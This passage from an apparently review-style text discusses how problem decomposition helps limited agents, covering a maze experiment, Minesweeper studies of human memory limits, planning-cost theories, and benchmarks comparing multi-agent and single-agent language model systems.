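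In one experiment, a maze of 625 squares had a key and a door at transitions that had passed, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The agent reached the key and the door by nearly the shortest route, but on the way to the pen and paper it wandered and often got stuck in loops. This shows that an agent can be reliable with a model that is right only in places, as long as its plans stay in those places. However, the certified pieces are single entries in a table of transitions, and the method doesn't require them to form groups with small interfaces.

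### How people divide a puzzle

Experiments on people can test directly whether dividing a problem helps a limited agent, because the experimenter can make the division easier or harder. *Decompose, Deduce, and Dispose* (Cheyette, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the computer game Minesweeper. Each number on the board is how many mines are in the squares around it, and the player has to work out which hidden squares contain them. A number constrains at most eight squares, but a deduction in one corner can affect another corner through a chain of constraints.

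After exclusions, the first experiment had 103 participants, who played twelve boards of 49 squares with 12 to 19 squares left to solve. The researchers chose the order of the squares and revealed the correct answer after each attempt. For half the boards, they chose an order that kept demands on memory low. Only one of the two groups could still see earlier answers on the board.

At the start of a game, the odds of a correct answer were less than half as high with the unhelpful order. The two groups began with about the same accuracy, but those who could see earlier answers maintained or improved it, while the others got worse as the game went on. Since the researchers controlled both the order and the display, this is good evidence that people reason better when they can solve a problem in small pieces and write down the results.

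In the second experiment, 55 people chose their own order but could see only a three-by-three window, which they moved with the mouse. They marked 92 per cent of squares correctly and took 141 seconds per board on average. The researchers compared their choices with a model of a player whose memory holds a limited number of bits.

The model stores a list of the mine arrangements that are still possible for a few squares. The number of bits needed to store A arrangements of V squares is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose A items from 2ⱽ. Three arrangements of five squares take 12.3 bits, and three arrangements of six squares take 15.3. If the list gets too long, the model drops some arrangements at random, which can lead to false conclusions. Before adding another number from the board to its reasoning, the model compares the expected gain in information with the time needed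 and the expected loss of information from memory. If the time and expected loss are too large, it tends to clear its memory and start on a different part of the board.

A capacity of 13.8 bits fitted the players best. The researchers then removed one feature of the model at a time and measured how much worse it predicted data they had not used for fitting:

| Feature removed | Fall in log likelihood |
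|---|---|
| Cost of time | 2,331 |
| Allowance for its own forgetting | 9,915 |
| Memory limit | 30,544 |

The model also predicted quite well when people would first solve a given square (a correlation of 0.75), but less well how long they would look at it (0.54). The comparison supports a model with a memory limit over one without, but all the alternatives were versions of the same model. The small window is a bigger problem. It forced people to look at the board one piece at a time, so the experiment can't show how much they would have divided the puzzle if they had seen all of it. The game also didn't involve chance, so it doesn't test how people divide problems under uncertainty.

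Correa and colleagues argued in 2023 that people divide tasks by weighing the value of a plan against the computation needed to find it. For example, a traveller might be able to cross a city directly in 10 stops, or through the central station in 12. With three choices at each stop, the traveller would search up to 59,049 sequences to find the direct route, but at most 1,458 to plan the six stops to the station and the six stops after it separately. Going through the station makes sense if the traveller would rather travel two extra stops than do the extra planning.

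Ho and colleagues argued in 2022 that people also simplify their picture of a task before they plan, leaving out objects that won't affect the plan. Someone walking to a door can ignore the chairs along the far wall. Choosing what to leave out has to be quick. With ten pieces of furniture, there are 1,024 possible sets of objects to keep, and comparing them all could take longer than planning with everything included.

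Cheyette and colleagues think their model adds to this work by specifying how a person chooses the next subproblem while solving the puzzle.

### One language model or several

AI developers often divide a task among several agents, each a language model that works in a loop and uses tools such as web search. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared such teams with single agents on six kinds of task. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the same tools and the same limit on total reasoning steps. In the four team designs, members worked alone and pooled their answers, reported to a coordinator, discussed the task among themselves, or both reported to a coordinator and discussed the task.

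The table gives the change in the average success rate relative to a single agent:

| Task | Worst team design | Best team design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Searching the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Working at a command line | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

In the financial tasks, different agents could search the news and company filings at the same time, and a coordinator could combine their findings. Even teams whose members never communicated did 57 per cent better than a single agent, which suggests that the parts of these tasks were nearly independent. In web searches, teams that discussed their findings did slightly better than a single agent, while teams without communication did much worse.

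Crafting objects in Minecraft is closer to a single chain of steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. When a coordinator split the same task among three agents, it assigned one to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to craft the wall. The first two jobs were unnecessary because the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. The agents then used much of their limited budget sending messages to each other.

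This fits the idea that dividing a task helps when its parts need to exchange little information, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because nobody varied only the links between the parts of a single task. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeds more than 45 per cent of the time. Single agents succeeded on 35 per cent of the financial tasks and 57 per cent of the crafting tasks, so some of the contrast may be due to difficulty rather than structure. The results for software and the command line are less certain than the others, because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

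The researchers also fitted a statistical model that predicts success from measurements such as the number of tools and the amount of communication. It explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in success rates in data not used to fit it. It was much better at identifying the best design, which it did in 87 per cent of new cases.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that in all these tests the agents received a task and then worked without a user. It describes a pre-registered comparison on 50 tasks that do involve a user, with three runs of each. The limit on how much text a team could generate was based on how much the single agent had used. Holding a different quantity equal can change which system wins, because most of the cost comes from the text the models read rather than the text they write.

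One problem in the divided system was at an interface. Only the database agent had the exact formats that the database tools required, and about three quarters of the orders to change a record did not go through exactly as written.
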